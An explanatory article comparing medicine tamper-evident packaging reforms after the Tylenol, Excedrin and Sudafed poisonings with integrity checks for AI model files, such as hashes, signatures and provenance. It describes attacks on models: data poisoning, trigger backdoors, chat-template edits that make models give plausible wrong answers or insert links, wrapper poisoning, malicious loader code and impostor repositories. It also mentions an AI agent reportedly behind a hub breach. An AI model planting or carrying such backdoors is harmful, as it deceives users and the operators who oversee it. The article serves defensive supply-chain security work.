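# Tamper-evidence for AI model weights and outputs: what product tampering reforms teach

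## What tamper-evidence is and how a model reaches its users

A package, seal or record is tamper-evident if anyone who interferes with it leaves a sign that a later checker can detect. Food jars, cargo containers and ballot boxes rely on tamper-evidence, as do medicine bottles, for which US law has required it since the Tylenol poisonings of 1982. It also matters for artificial intelligence, because a trained AI model is a set of files that one organisation makes and many others copy, modify and run, and changing such a file leaves no visible sign. Developers now use cryptographic checks and signed records to make these changes detectable.

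### A jar lid and three conditions

Many jars of salsa or baby food have a safety button, a small circle in the middle of the metal lid. According to the US Department of Agriculture's guide *Closures for Glass Containers* (2021), the button reveals jars with little or no vacuum and shows consumers when a jar is properly sealed. On a common type of packing line, steam pushes the air out of the space above the food, a machine puts on the cap, and the steam condenses, leaving a partial vacuum. Outside air pressure then holds the button down. When someone opens the jar, air rushes in and the button pops up.

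A lid like this could be described as tamper-proof, tamper-resistant or tamper-evident. A tamper-proof jar would be one that nobody could interfere with. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, rejected the term after years of leading a Los Alamos National Laboratory team that tried to defeat seals. He argued that nobody can prove a device is invincible, and that a seal nobody could tamper with could not record tampering either. A tamper-resistant jar would be hard to open, perhaps because it was locked in a metal cage. The ordinary jar is tamper-evident, because anyone can open it in two seconds but the raised button shows that someone has. Johnston (2006) wrote in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* that seals are often easy to break, and that their value lies in being difficult to repair. Unlike burglar alarms, seals don't alert anyone, so somebody has to inspect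 them to find the evidence.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses "tamper-evident" in its packaging rules for a similar reason. The agency explained in a 1998 Federal Register notice that the word directs consumers to signs of tampering without implying that a package is hard to breach.

For computing devices, the reference entry *Tamper Evidence* asks for an irreversible physical change that a later audit can observe. "Irreversible" and "audit" each point to a condition that a tamper-evident design has to meet, and the jar shows the need for one more:

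1. The sign must be hard to forge.
2. Someone must look for it.
3. The contents must have been sound at the moment of sealing.

Even a jar's seal can be forged. Screwing the lid back on an opened jar leaves the button up, but someone who can draw a new vacuum can pull it down again. *Tamper Evident* (Smith, 2023), a history of these lids, quotes a patent filing from the lid maker Continental White Cap that addresses this with a stiffer button that takes more force to flip. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Tamper-evident packaging requirements for over-the-counter (OTC) human drug products* demand either a design that nobody can duplicate with commonly available materials or processes, or a seal with an identifying feature such as a logo. How hard a seal is to forge depends on the adversary's skill and budget. Johnston reported that every seal his team had studied could be removed and the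 container resealed without detection.

Tamper-evidence works only if someone checks for it. *Food Tampering*, FDA's advice page for shoppers, recommends checking that the button on the lid is down. A 3M patent filing, which Smith also quotes, lists ways this check can fail. Background noise can drown out the pop, the user may not know that a missing pop means anything, and the centre of the lid moves only about a millimetre. So that buyers know what to check, the medicine rule requires a label that names the tamper-evident feature, placed where it will survive if somebody removes the feature. Without the label, a buyer who finds no shrink band around a bottle has no reason to think there was one.

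The button also doesn't show what the factory put in the jar. It goes down even if the salsa was bad before the machine put on the cap. Johnston's catalogue of attacks on seals includes a category for sabotage of the sealing process, such as sealing a container whose door is not closed.

A seal also doesn't show who packed the product. Kilcullen (2015), in *Authentication Based Solutions to Counterfeiting of Manufactured Goods*, pointed out that a counterfeiter can put a fake drug in an intact package, so the buyer needs a separate check on the maker's identity. Johnston's results contradict his other claim, that intact packaging guarantees nobody has interfered with the product, but his point about identity still holds.

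### From training data to an output

Suppose a company trains a language model and releases it with open weights, meaning that anyone may download its files and run them on their own machines. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), describes the route such a model usually takes to its users.

The company first collects text and copies it into its own storage. Staff and programs then remove duplicates, repair formats, add labels and sometimes generate extra examples with another model. Each of these operations changes the dataset, which is so large that people can seldom review it with confidence afterward. An outsider or an employee can exploit this by planting training examples to change what the model learns, which is called data poisoning.

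Training turns the data into weights. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one quantity inside the model affects another, and a large model has billions of them. The weights start out more or less random. The training program feeds a stretch of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows, and measures the gap as a single number, the loss. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. It also saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, so that an interrupted run can resume.

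The company then usually trains the model further. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the example of a developer fine-tuning a general image-recognition model on medical scans until it can flag abnormalities in X-rays. They describe fine-tuning as freezing most of the weights and updating only the last few computations, but the term now also covers updating every weight, or leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. For a chat model, human raters score sample answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Any of this training can introduce a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase.

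For the release, the company writes the weights to files and uploads them to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face for publishing and downloading models. The person who uploads the files may not be the person who trained the model. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish the "trainer" from the "publisher" because the trainer may have no reason to trust the publisher or the storage system between them. Files in formats that use pickle, a standard way of saving objects in the programming language Python, can run arbitrary code on the computer that loads them. The white paper recommends safetensors instead, which stores the weights without executable code.

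Other people now change the model, mostly for good reasons. A volunteer might convert the files to the layout that a particular program expects, and compress them to fit on a laptop. Quantization, the usual compression method, rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarser scale. A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes. At 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values, and the files shrink to a little over 4 gigabytes, including the scaling factors that blocks of weights share. The rounding error grows as the number of bits falls, so Chaudhuri and colleagues are too confident when they say, as a general rule, that the lost precision is too small to make the model mispredict. The volunteer uploads the result, a derived model, under a new name, and someone else may create another derived model by fine-tuning that copy or merging it with a different model.

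At the end of the route, an operator downloads one of the many copies, loads it on a server and connects it to an application. The application sends a user's question to the server along with the operator's instructions, and the server uses the weights to compute a text reply. The user sees only that reply. They have no model file to check, and they generally can't find out which copy of the model produced the reply or whether the operator edited it on the way.

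The first large difference between a model and a jar is how often each is legitimately opened. The factory seals a jar once and the customer opens it once, so any opening in between is suspect. People routinely open and repack a model many times, and a seal on the original files breaks at each legitimate change just as it would at a malicious one.

### Why nobody can read the weights

When the seal on ordinary software is missing or broken, a reviewer can still inspect the code. If a payment program contains a line that requires a manager's approval for any transfer above $1,000, the reviewer can find that line, or notice if someone has deleted it. A model's weight files contain no such line, only a very long series of numbers such as 0.0127 and −0.0034. Any one behaviour depends on a great many of these numbers, each of which also affects many other answers.

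Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that a person cannot predict what a model will do by analysing its weights, and that testing gives only a partial picture because testers can try only a small fraction of possible inputs. They contrast this with compiled software, which specialists can feasibly take apart. In a 2023 post on its security blog, Google instead compared inspecting a model to searching for malware in a compiled program, and judged inspection insufficient to establish whether someone had put bad behaviour into the model. Researchers have since worked out what some internal parts of models do, but nobody can yet certify a weight file by reading it. The practical alternative is to record the file while it is known to be good and compare later copies with that record.

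### Hashes and signatures

The record can be very short. A hash function takes a file of any size and computes a fixed-length value from it, the hash, which works as a fingerprint. The widely used function SHA-256 always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the input is one word or a one-gigabyte video. Osterrieder (2025), in *Hash Functions*, gives the hashes of two words that differ only in a capital letter:

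```
blockchain
ef7797e13d3a75526946a3bcf00daec9fc9c9c4d51ddc7cc5df888f74dd434d1

Blockchain
625da44e4eaf58d61cf048d168aa6f5e492dea166d8bb54ec06c30de07db57e1
```

Computers store "b" and "B" as codes that differ by one bit, but the two hashes match at only 2 of their 64 positions, when about 4 would match by chance. Changing one bit of a 16-gigabyte weight file scrambles its hash just as thoroughly, so comparing two short strings reveals a change that no one would find by reading the weights.

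Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are infinitely many possible files but a finite number of hashes. The method is safe as long as nobody can find such a pair in practice. A hash function can lose this protection over time. Osterrieder lists the older function MD5 as broken and SHA-1 as deprecated.

An attacker can also forge a hash on its own much more simply, by replacing both the file and its hash, since computing a hash requires no secret (Krzyzanowski, 2026, *Authenticating Messages with Shared Secrets*). For example, a publisher posts the text "Blockchain" with its hash, which begins 625d. An attacker who controls the website replaces the text with "blockchain" and posts the new hash, which begins ef77. A visitor who downloads the text and recomputes the hash gets a match.

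A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher creates two linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares. To sign "Blockchain", the publisher's software computes the hash 625d… and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The visitor's software computes the hash of the text it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that hash. If the attacker has substituted "blockchain", the hash is ef77…, the old signature does not match it, and the attacker cannot make a new one without the private key.

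The attacker can still sign the altered text with their own key, so the visitor has to know from a reliable source which public key belongs to the publisher. Kilcullen saw the same problem in drug packaging. If the packet names the website for checking its code, a counterfeiter can print a fake website's address instead.

A model's publisher signs the weight files, or a list of their hashes, in one of several formats. Google says this assures users that they have the exact model the trainer uploaded, even if someone has broken into the hub. The closest physical equivalent is the "anti-evidence" seal, which Johnston favoured over conventional seals. It stores information when the container is closed and erases it when the container is opened, so an intruder has no alarm to hide. A signature likewise becomes invalid as soon as anyone alters the file. But an attacker can also delete the signature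 altogether, much like removing a shrink band, and an unsigned model loads and runs like any other unless the user's software requires a signature.

A signature doesn't show whether a model was sound when the publisher signed it. A model that learned from poisoned data or carries a backdoor still passes verification. To judge whether it was sound, a user needs its provenance, the record of what went into the model, who made it and how. The chain of custody is the record of everyone who held or changed the model between its making and its use. Chaudhuri and colleagues want the training system to generate and sign the provenance while it builds the model, so that nobody can change the record later without detection. The provenance may identify the dataset but not reveal that some of its examples are poisoned. It is most useful after someone discovers a bad dataset or a compromised training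 machine and has to work out which models it affected.

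## What the medicine packaging reforms required, and where they failed

The United States has had a tamper-evidence rule for nonprescription medicines since November 1982. The FDA tightened it in 1989 and again in 1998, each time after tampering had killed people despite the existing rule. All of these killings involved two-piece hard gelatin capsules, made of two cups, one slightly wider than the other, which the factory fills with powder and pushes together. Anyone can pull the halves apart, replace the powder and close the capsule again.

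### Seven deaths in 1982

In 1982, someone put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Extra-Strength Tylenol. On 29 September, Mary Kellerman, a 12-year-old in a Chicago suburb, took the drug for a cold and died that morning. Adam Janus, 27, died the same day a few miles away. His brother and sister-in-law, grieving at his house, took capsules from a bottle they found there and also died. Three more women died before public warnings reached them or took effect, according to HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves*.

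The victims' bottles came from four production lots and five shops, according to the encyclopedia entry *Product Tampering*. Police concluded that the killer had taken bottles out of shops, emptied and refilled some of the capsules, and put the bottles back on the shelves. This was not difficult because the capsules came in a plastic snap-top bottle with cotton wadding in its neck, inside a cardboard carton, and neither the bottle nor the carton had a seal. The packaging complied with every federal requirement of the time.

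The FDA published its first rule on 5 November, five weeks after the first deaths, building on recommendations it had worked out with industry experts. The FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994) summarises the rule's requirements. A package needed an indicator, or a barrier to entry, that could reasonably be expected to show consumers that someone had tampered with it. The feature had to be distinctive, so that a tamperer couldn't simply replace it, and the label had to tell buyers what to look for. After recalling Tylenol nationwide, its maker, Johnson & Johnson, introduced a carton with glued flaps, a plastic seal over the cap and neck, and a foil seal under the cap.

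### Three more in 1986

Diane Elsroth, 23, died in New York State on 8 February 1986 after taking two Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that contained cyanide. Investigators found a second contaminated bottle in the same county. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Discounts Tampering at Tylenol Plant* shows how little they could learn from the packaging. FBI agents first said they had no evidence of tampering, and a district attorney believed someone had altered the capsules before they left the factory. But the two bottles came from different factories, one in Pennsylvania and one in Puerto Rico, and the FBI later judged contamination during manufacture unlikely.

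The FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, described signs of tampering on the capsules themselves. A yellowish-brown colour showed through when he held them to the light, and the two halves did not line up.

Later that year, cyanide in capsules of another painkiller, Excedrin, killed Bruce Nickell and Sue Snow in Washington State. Nickell's wife, Stella, had poisoned him for insurance money. She contaminated the Excedrin that Snow bought so that her husband's death would look like random tampering.

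The FDA responded by requiring that, from February 1990, hard capsules have at least two tamper-resistant features, such as a band around the bottle's neck and a foil seal across its mouth. A manufacturer that sealed the capsules themselves needed only one. The agency reasoned that an extra feature would make buyers more likely to notice signs of tampering. A second seal helps if it is harder to forge than the first or easier to notice, but it does little for a buyer who checks neither seal.

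### The Sudafed capsules of 1991

In February 1991 two people in Washington State died, and a third became gravely ill, after taking counterfeit capsules of the decongestant Sudafed that contained cyanide. Genuine Sudafed came in a blister card, which holds each capsule in its own plastic pocket behind a foil backing, and the card came in a carton. Each capsule also had a band of blue gelatin. This packaging met the stricter rule of 1989. The FDA listed what was wrong with the poisoned packs:

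- The counterfeit capsules were larger than the genuine ones.
- They had no company logo and no "Sudafed" imprint.
- They had no blue gelatin band.
- Someone had cut the foil backing of the blister card.
- The lot numbers on the card did not match those on the carton.
- The capsules held a yellowish powder, while genuine Sudafed contained white granules.

The poisoner did not have to open and reseal Sudafed's banded capsules, because swapping in capsules without bands was enough. The FDA called the tampering crude and its signs conspicuous, and they were, to an investigator with a genuine pack for comparison. But a person with a cold, who may never have bought Sudafed before, would notice the missing blue band only if they knew the capsules should have one.

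### What changed in 1998

The FDA set up a task force after these deaths and proposed a new rule in 1994. The final rule, *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998), gave manufacturers a year to seal every two-piece hard capsule it covered. They could put a gelatin band around the join, weld the halves with sound waves, or fuse them with solvents or gentle heat. A sealed capsule needed only one more tamper-evident feature, on its package.

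The agency argued that nobody could open and rejoin a sealed capsule without leaving obvious marks. It also thought buyers might notice a damaged capsule more readily than a missing wrapper they did not know to expect.

Two commenters objected that manufacturers already sealed most of these capsules. The FDA replied that the few unsealed products gave tamperers a supply of lookalikes to put in other packs, so sealing them would protect the rest. But the rule did not cover dietary supplements, which weakens this argument. Packaging World's *Drug makers worry over new FDA rules* suggested that there might be thousands of supplements in hard capsules, and a tamperer could buy those instead.

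The rule also replaced "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident", to shift the emphasis from the package to the buyer's vigilance. Manufacturers may choose their own wording, but a label must not imply that a product is tamper-resistant or tamper-proof. William Bradley of the manufacturers' trade association told Packaging World he knew of no evidence that either term affected how consumers responded to the label. The FDA conceded that people who seldom read labels might miss the change, but still wanted the labels to be accurate.

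Some commenters wanted more from manufacturers. One complained that the rule shifted the burden onto sick and poor consumers. The FDA replied that no package can be tamper-proof, so consumers have to take some responsibility. Another commenter asked for packages that really did resist tampering, and the FDA replied that elderly and disabled people would avoid medicines they could not open.

The FDA first estimated that 12 products needed sealing. A commenter put the number at 22 or more, and the agency accepted 22. At $250,000 for each sealing machine, that came to $5.5 million. The agency estimated that changing the wording on labels would cost another $10 million, for a one-time total of $15.5 million. About 9,300 of the 62,000 products and package sizes on the market used the old term, by its estimate, and manufacturers would have to reprint about 7,450 of those labels ahead of schedule.

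Peter Finkle of Yerba Prima, a company with 15 employees, expected sealing to add $1 to $2 to the price of a bottle. Another commenter estimated 35 to 55 cents per 100 capsules. The FDA gave no figure for the benefits because it could not predict precisely how many lives the rule would save.

### The rule as it stands

The current rule is section 211.132 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its six paragraphs, (a) to (f), address many of the tricks described above.

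Under paragraph (a), a covered medicine without the required package or label counts as adulterated, misbranded or both, even if nobody has touched the contents. (That provision still uses the older term "tamper-resistant".) Skin products, toothpastes and other dental cleaners, insulin and lozenges are exempt. The FDA has explained that people are less likely to tamper with skin products, dental products and insulin, and that tampering with skin or dental products would do less harm.

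Paragraph (b) applies to medicines that the public can reach while they are on sale, so it doesn't cover a bottle kept behind the counter. It defines a tamper-evident package as one with an indicator or barrier which, if "breached or missing", should give consumers visible evidence of tampering. This feature can be on the bottle, the carton or both, and it must survive reasonable handling in the factory, in transit and on the shelf. Buyers would learn to ignore torn seals if they often tore by accident.

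The same paragraph contains the requirement, described earlier, for a package that is hard to copy ("distinctive by design") or carries an identifying mark. FDA's *CPG Sec. 450.500* (1992), a guide to enforcing the rule, rejects several kinds of seal:

| Seal | The FDA's objection |
|---|---|
| Adhesive tape | People can remove it and put it back without a trace |
| Foam seal stuck across the bottle's mouth | The same |
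| Cellophane with overlapping end flaps | People may open and reseal the flaps |
| Cellulose band, applied wet | Many people know how to remove and reapply it |
| Tinted band or wrapper with no other mark | The public may be able to get the same material |
| Carton with glued end flaps | It cannot meet the standard as currently made |

The last of these had been one of the three seals on the repackaged Tylenol. The guide allowed for future improvements in adhesives and cartons, and recommended that manufacturers use a different proprietary mark for each size of a product.

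Paragraph (b) also requires hard capsules to be sealed. The guide warns that a sealed capsule is not itself a tamper-resistant package and still needs one around it.

Paragraph (c) requires a prominent label that remains if the seal is lost and that identifies every tamper-evident feature, including any capsule seal. Some manufacturers had read the earlier wording as covering only the outside of the package. If a feature relies on a printed mark, the label must mention the mark. The regulation's example label describes "an imprinted seal around the neck", so a plain replacement band would not match it.

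The 1992 guide addresses ways a tamperer could remove this statement. Manufacturers may not rely on a statement printed on a bottle cap that someone could easily swap for a blank one, or on a statement that appears only in the leaflet inside. If the seal is on an outer carton and the bottle could pass for a product sold without a carton, the bottle must carry a notice telling the buyer to expect one. Otherwise a tamperer could remove both the seal and the statement by throwing away the carton.

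The remaining paragraphs are administrative. Under paragraph (d), a manufacturer can petition for an exemption, but must explain why compliance is unnecessary or impossible and what else it can do to reduce the risk. Under (e), companies with approved drugs can change their packaging and labels to comply before the FDA approves the change, but they need approval before they start sealing capsules. Under (f), the separate rules on child-resistant packaging remain in force.

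### Criminal penalties

Before 1983 the packaging rule had no matching federal law aimed specifically at the tamperer. Congress supplied one that October with the Federal Anti-Tampering Act. The U.S. Code's *Tampering with consumer products* contains its current text, with these maximum prison terms:

| Offence | Maximum term |
|---|---|
| Tampering with extreme indifference to the risk of death or injury | 10 years, also for an attempt |
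| The same, causing serious bodily injury | 20 years |
| The same, causing death | Life |
| Conspiring to tamper in this way | 10 years |
| Tainting a product or falsifying its label to seriously harm a business | 3 years |
| Knowingly spreading a false report of dangerous tainting | 5 years |
| Making a believable threat to tamper dangerously | 5 years |
| Putting writing in a product before its sale, without permission (added in 2002) | 1 year, or 3 for a repeat offence |

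Courts can also impose fines. The main offence covers a product's label and container as well as its contents. The Department of Justice cites a case in which the defendant altered the "use-before" date on packing slips and invoices for heart pacemakers, and the court treated this as tampering.

The offences of lying and threatening matter because hoaxes are common. David Lance, a security manager at the food company Heinz, wrote in the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin (1988) that people who threaten to poison a product rarely do it, but manufacturers have to treat each threat as real until they know otherwise. Edward Arlen Marks tampered with the cold remedy Contac and other SmithKline products to profit from a fall in the company's share price. Withdrawing the products cost the company more than $40 million, and a judge sentenced Marks to 27 years under the Act.

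Stella Nickell received two 90-year terms in 1988 for the Excedrin killings. HeinOnline describes her as the first person convicted under the Act, but Lance had already reported Marks's sentence that April. Lance thought the law was undoubtedly a deterrent, though he acknowledged that it had not stopped tamperers, and he gave no evidence of how many it had put off. Nobody has been convicted of the 1982 murders, which remained unsolved more than 40 years later, according to WTTW's *Who Committed the Tylenol Murders?*

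### From capsules to caplets

Within two weeks of Elsroth's death, Johnson & Johnson stopped making over-the-counter capsules, which poisoners had exploited. Its chairman, James Burke, said the company could not control what happened to them after they left the plant. He explained in The Press' *Pain-killer sales stopped* (1986) that after 1982 the company had sealed its bottles, waited for a reliable way to seal the capsules, and encouraged customers to move gradually to caplets. A caplet is a solid tablet shaped like a capsule, so it has no halves to separate and no loose powder to replace.

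A caplet is tamper-resistant, so it protects even a customer who never looks at the seal. But switching from capsules to caplets was expensive. Time's *A Hard Decision to Swallow* reported that capsules made up about 30 percent of Tylenol's estimated $525 million in 1985 sales, and that recalling and abandoning them could cost up to $150 million. Johnson & Johnson later recorded an $85 million after-tax charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Scare Cited as J&J Reports Loss*.

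Most other companies kept their capsules. SmithKline found that about half of the consumers it polled wanted Contac capsules back. The Los Angeles Times' *Contac Coming Back in Caplets--and Capsules* reported that the company offered both a caplet and a redesigned capsule. The new capsule was clear, so that buyers could see foreign material inside, and had a double wrapping of gelatin and a red seal.

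The FDA considered banning hard capsules in 1986 and again after the Sudafed deaths, but decided against it mainly because capsules are useful. Many people find them easier to swallow, so they may be more likely to take their medicine. Making a tablet can damage some ingredients, and uncoated tablets can chip in transit and deliver too small a dose. Capsules often need fewer inactive ingredients, some of which cause allergic reactions, and they suit medicines that release slowly. Their colours and printing help patients, and doctors treating an overdose, tell medicines apart. Keeping capsules behind the counter would have preserved these benefits, but the FDA thought that customers would find it harder to compare products, and that shops with little space would stock fewer of them.

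The FDA also worried that a ban would create a false sense of security about tablets, liquids and other forms. When four commenters made the same objection to sealed capsules, the FDA dismissed it, saying that the extra confidence might have some basis in fact. A ban would have given consumers at least as good a reason for confidence. The worry about poisoners moving to other products is better supported, since *Product Tampering* lists a 1992 case involving a headache powder, which has no capsule.

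### Whether the reforms reduced harm

The FDA wrote in 1998 that the first rule had significantly reduced the risk of tampering, but it gave no measurement. The agency's history of the rule lists seven deaths in 1982, three in 1986 and two in 1991. These twelve deaths came from perhaps four crimes, so one more or one fewer poisoner would have changed the trend. The number of deaths per crime did fall, from seven to one or two. Better seals may have contributed to that, but so may faster warnings or the number of packs each poisoner chose to contaminate.

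Wider counts include food and drink. Lance counted 12 deaths between 1982 and early 1988, all from cyanide. *Product Tampering Crime* (Logan, 1993) counted at least 14 over about a decade. The two Sudafed deaths would account for the difference. Logan concluded that tampering crime had become more common over that period, during which the FDA introduced its first two packaging rules.

Reports of tampering are more common than deaths, but they rise and fall with news coverage. Authorities counted 270 incidents nationwide in the month after the Chicago poisonings, according to Time. The FDA then considered only 36 of them genuine, according to a magazine article of the time quoted by Snopes. The FDA began compiling monthly figures in 1984, and these varied widely while the packaging rule stayed the same. They jumped from 20 to 200 after people found pins and needles in Girl Scout cookies, then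 fell to about 10 when the press lost interest. They reached 326 after Elsroth's death and 456 a month later, during a scare about glass in baby food. In 1987 and 1988, with no widely publicised case, they dropped to their lowest level yet.

Publicity about tampering can inspire real crimes as well as false alarms, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of a seal. A year with few incidents might mean that packaging deterred tamperers, or that there was little publicity to inspire them.

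Citeline's *Acceptable Tamper-Resistant Packaging* quotes the FDA as saying that, since 1986, many manufacturers had also voluntarily replaced unsealed capsules with sealed ones or other kinds of pill. By 1994 fewer than 50 over-the-counter products in hard capsules remained, and manufacturers already sealed 75 to 90 percent of those. The last deaths in the FDA's account came more than eight years before capsule sealing became compulsory, so the 1998 rule can't explain why they stopped. The packaging rules probably made undetected tampering harder, but the disappearance of unsealed capsules, the easiest target, explains the decline at least as well.

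### Lessons for design

1. Remove the vulnerable part where possible. A solid caplet protects people who never check a seal, although some uses may still need the capsule.
2. Seal the item as well as its container, because a tamperer may get through the outer layers or replace them.
3. Plan for substitution. A seal on the genuine item does nothing against a counterfeit unless the buyer knows that the seal should be there.
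4. Describe the intact product somewhere that a tamperer cannot remove along with the seal.
5. Keep testing approved seals, and withdraw approval when people learn to forge them.
6. Record attacks and false alarms separately from the start, so that a change in publicity doesn't look like a change in safety.

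## Finding the points where a model can be altered

Seals on medicine bottles were a suitable response to the 1982 Tylenol murders because police had concluded that the killer poisoned the capsules after they reached shops. Seals would not have helped if someone had poisoned the powder at the factory, before the bottles were sealed. Anyone who wants to protect an AI model likewise has to work out who can alter it, and at what stage, before choosing a way to detect tampering.

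One method is to follow the model from training data to output and list, at each stage, everything that can affect its behaviour, who can change it, and what a later checker could compare it with. For example, a clinic might download a compressed chat model from a hub and run it on its own server. The developer's staff could have changed the training data or the weights. The volunteer who compressed the model could have changed anything in the file, and so could someone who stole the volunteer's password or broke into the hub. The clinic's own administrator can still change the copy on the server. Even if the developer signed the original release, compression changed the file, so that signature can't be used to verify the clinic's copy.

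### More than the weights

The clinic's list has to include more than weights. A downloaded model usually comes with a configuration file that describes its structure, a tokenizer that splits text into numbered pieces, a chat template, and sometimes Python code for loading the model.

A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single stretch of text a language model takes as input. It marks where the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the reply begin. It runs before every reply and can contain conditions, so an attacker can make it add an instruction, which the user never sees, whenever a certain phrase appears.

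Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how much an attacker could do by changing the template alone. They used GGUF, a popular format for compressed models that packs the template and the weights into one file. They took 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, and added fewer than ten lines to each template. If a question contained a trigger phrase, a polite request for precision, the new lines inserted a hidden instruction to give plausible wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions with each template, first without the trigger phrase and then with it.

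The models answered 90% of the questions correctly on average with the original template and no trigger, but only 15% with the altered template and the trigger. The altered template or the trigger alone changed accuracy by only about two percentage points. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had planned a career in medicine for him, when the correct answer was the priesthood.

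In a second experiment, the altered template made models include an attacker's web address in their replies about 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. Three of the models gave similar results when run with four different programs.

Fogel and colleagues also tested AI agents, which use tools such as email and banking software. On one benchmark, the attack redirected the three models in 61%, 69% and 19% of trials. The paper's summary slightly overstates the results by describing the attack as bypassing every defence tested. On another benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate against one model from 83% to 36%, though it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate task. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that also requires no training.

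Unlike weights, a template is text that a person can read. Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing it line by line with the one the model's developer published. Many organisations customise their templates for good reasons, so someone has to judge each difference. A hub may still be able to manage this, because the more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates. When the researchers uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, its automatic scans raised no warning. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

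An attacker can also alter the software around the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) examines the wrapper, a program that prepares prompts and formats replies, and its settings file. The researchers split a trigger between the two, so that a reviewer who examined either file alone would find little to suspect. When the two halves matched, the wrapper changed the model's finished reply. The researchers used harmless changes, such as adding a banner. The method needs no access to the weights, so it also worked with closed models that customers reach over the internet.

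They tested 15 models. On the five in the main comparison, the change survived in 91% to 100% of replies with no defence, and in 68% to 82% with any of four defences. With one of these, a signature that covered the weights and software packages but not the wrapper and settings, the change survived in 75% to 82% of replies. The signature is unlikely to have caused this modest drop, because it did not cover the altered files. The paper attributes such variation to how programs format and filter the replies.

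Arif and colleagues argue that signing the whole bundle would block the attack, since changing either file would invalidate the signature. This is true if the attacker makes the change after signing. The attack also needs a secret key on the machine where the wrapper runs, so an attacker who only publishes the two files can't trigger it.

The code that loads a model gives attackers a more direct way in. Some models come with Python programs that run on the user's computer if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) examined this practice across several model hubs in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, which they describe as the first large-scale study of it. Turning the setting off should prevent such code from running, but in June 2026 Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. SiliconANGLE's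 *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) explains that a malicious configuration file could run code even with the setting off. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, according to Tarre (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*. Users of those versions could have been attacked through a configuration file even if they had read every Python file in the download and found nothing wrong.

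### A genuine model altered after release

News reports often use "poisoned model" for four different situations. Someone may alter a genuine model after its release, publish an imitation under a trusted name, publish a harmful model of their own, or corrupt a model while its developer is making it. How useful a signature is depends on which of these happened.

Altering a released model is the closest match to the Tylenol poisonings, and it is the kind of tampering that signatures detect best. The altered file no longer matches the developer's signature, so anyone who checks the signature will detect the change. An attacker who broke into a hub might be able to alter many models at once. An intruder got into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026, but the company saw no evidence of tampering with its public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*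 (2026).

In the best-known demonstration, *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model output Yuri Gagarin's name. They used an editing method called ROME, which treats part of the model as a store of associations between subjects and facts. ROME adjusts the weights in that part so that one subject leads to a new fact, while the facts for other subjects stay nearly the same.

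Huynh and Hardouin then ran both models on ToxiGen, a standard benchmark, and found that the models' accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that benchmarks could hardly detect such an edit. ToxiGen is a weak test of this because it concerns hateful language, not moon landings. But a tester with a better benchmark would still have to guess which fact to ask about. Comparing the file's hash with that of EleutherAI's original would have revealed the change without anyone knowing what to look for.

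### An impostor under a trusted name

Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload models to the group's page, so Huynh and Hardouin opened an account called EleuterAI, without the "h", for their version. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI but didn't mention that the model was rigged.

An impostor can sign the files with their own key, so signing exposes the fake only if the user's software checks for the real publisher's key. Similarly, the missing blue band exposed the poisoned Sudafed only to buyers who knew to look for it.

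A more harmful imitation appeared in the spring of 2026, after OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text. Someone using the account Open-OSS published a project with the same name and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word (The Hacker News, 2026). The download included a program that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. The project climbed Hugging Face's popularity charts and reportedly passed 244,000 downloads before its removal, according to PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository*. A cautious user who took popularity as a sign of safety would have been misled.

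Some fake models copy only the name of a real one. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) describes a campaign that Pluto Security uncovered on Hugging Face. From September 2026, seven accounts published 31 repositories (project pages) disguised as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 model. Users had downloaded them more than 32,000 times.

The most popular repository was downloaded 28,412 times and contained no model. It held a script that installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner if the user had allowed the download's Python code to run. Hugging Face's scanners, which looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, missed it. The site removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 and cautioned that the download count doesn't equal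 the number of infected servers.

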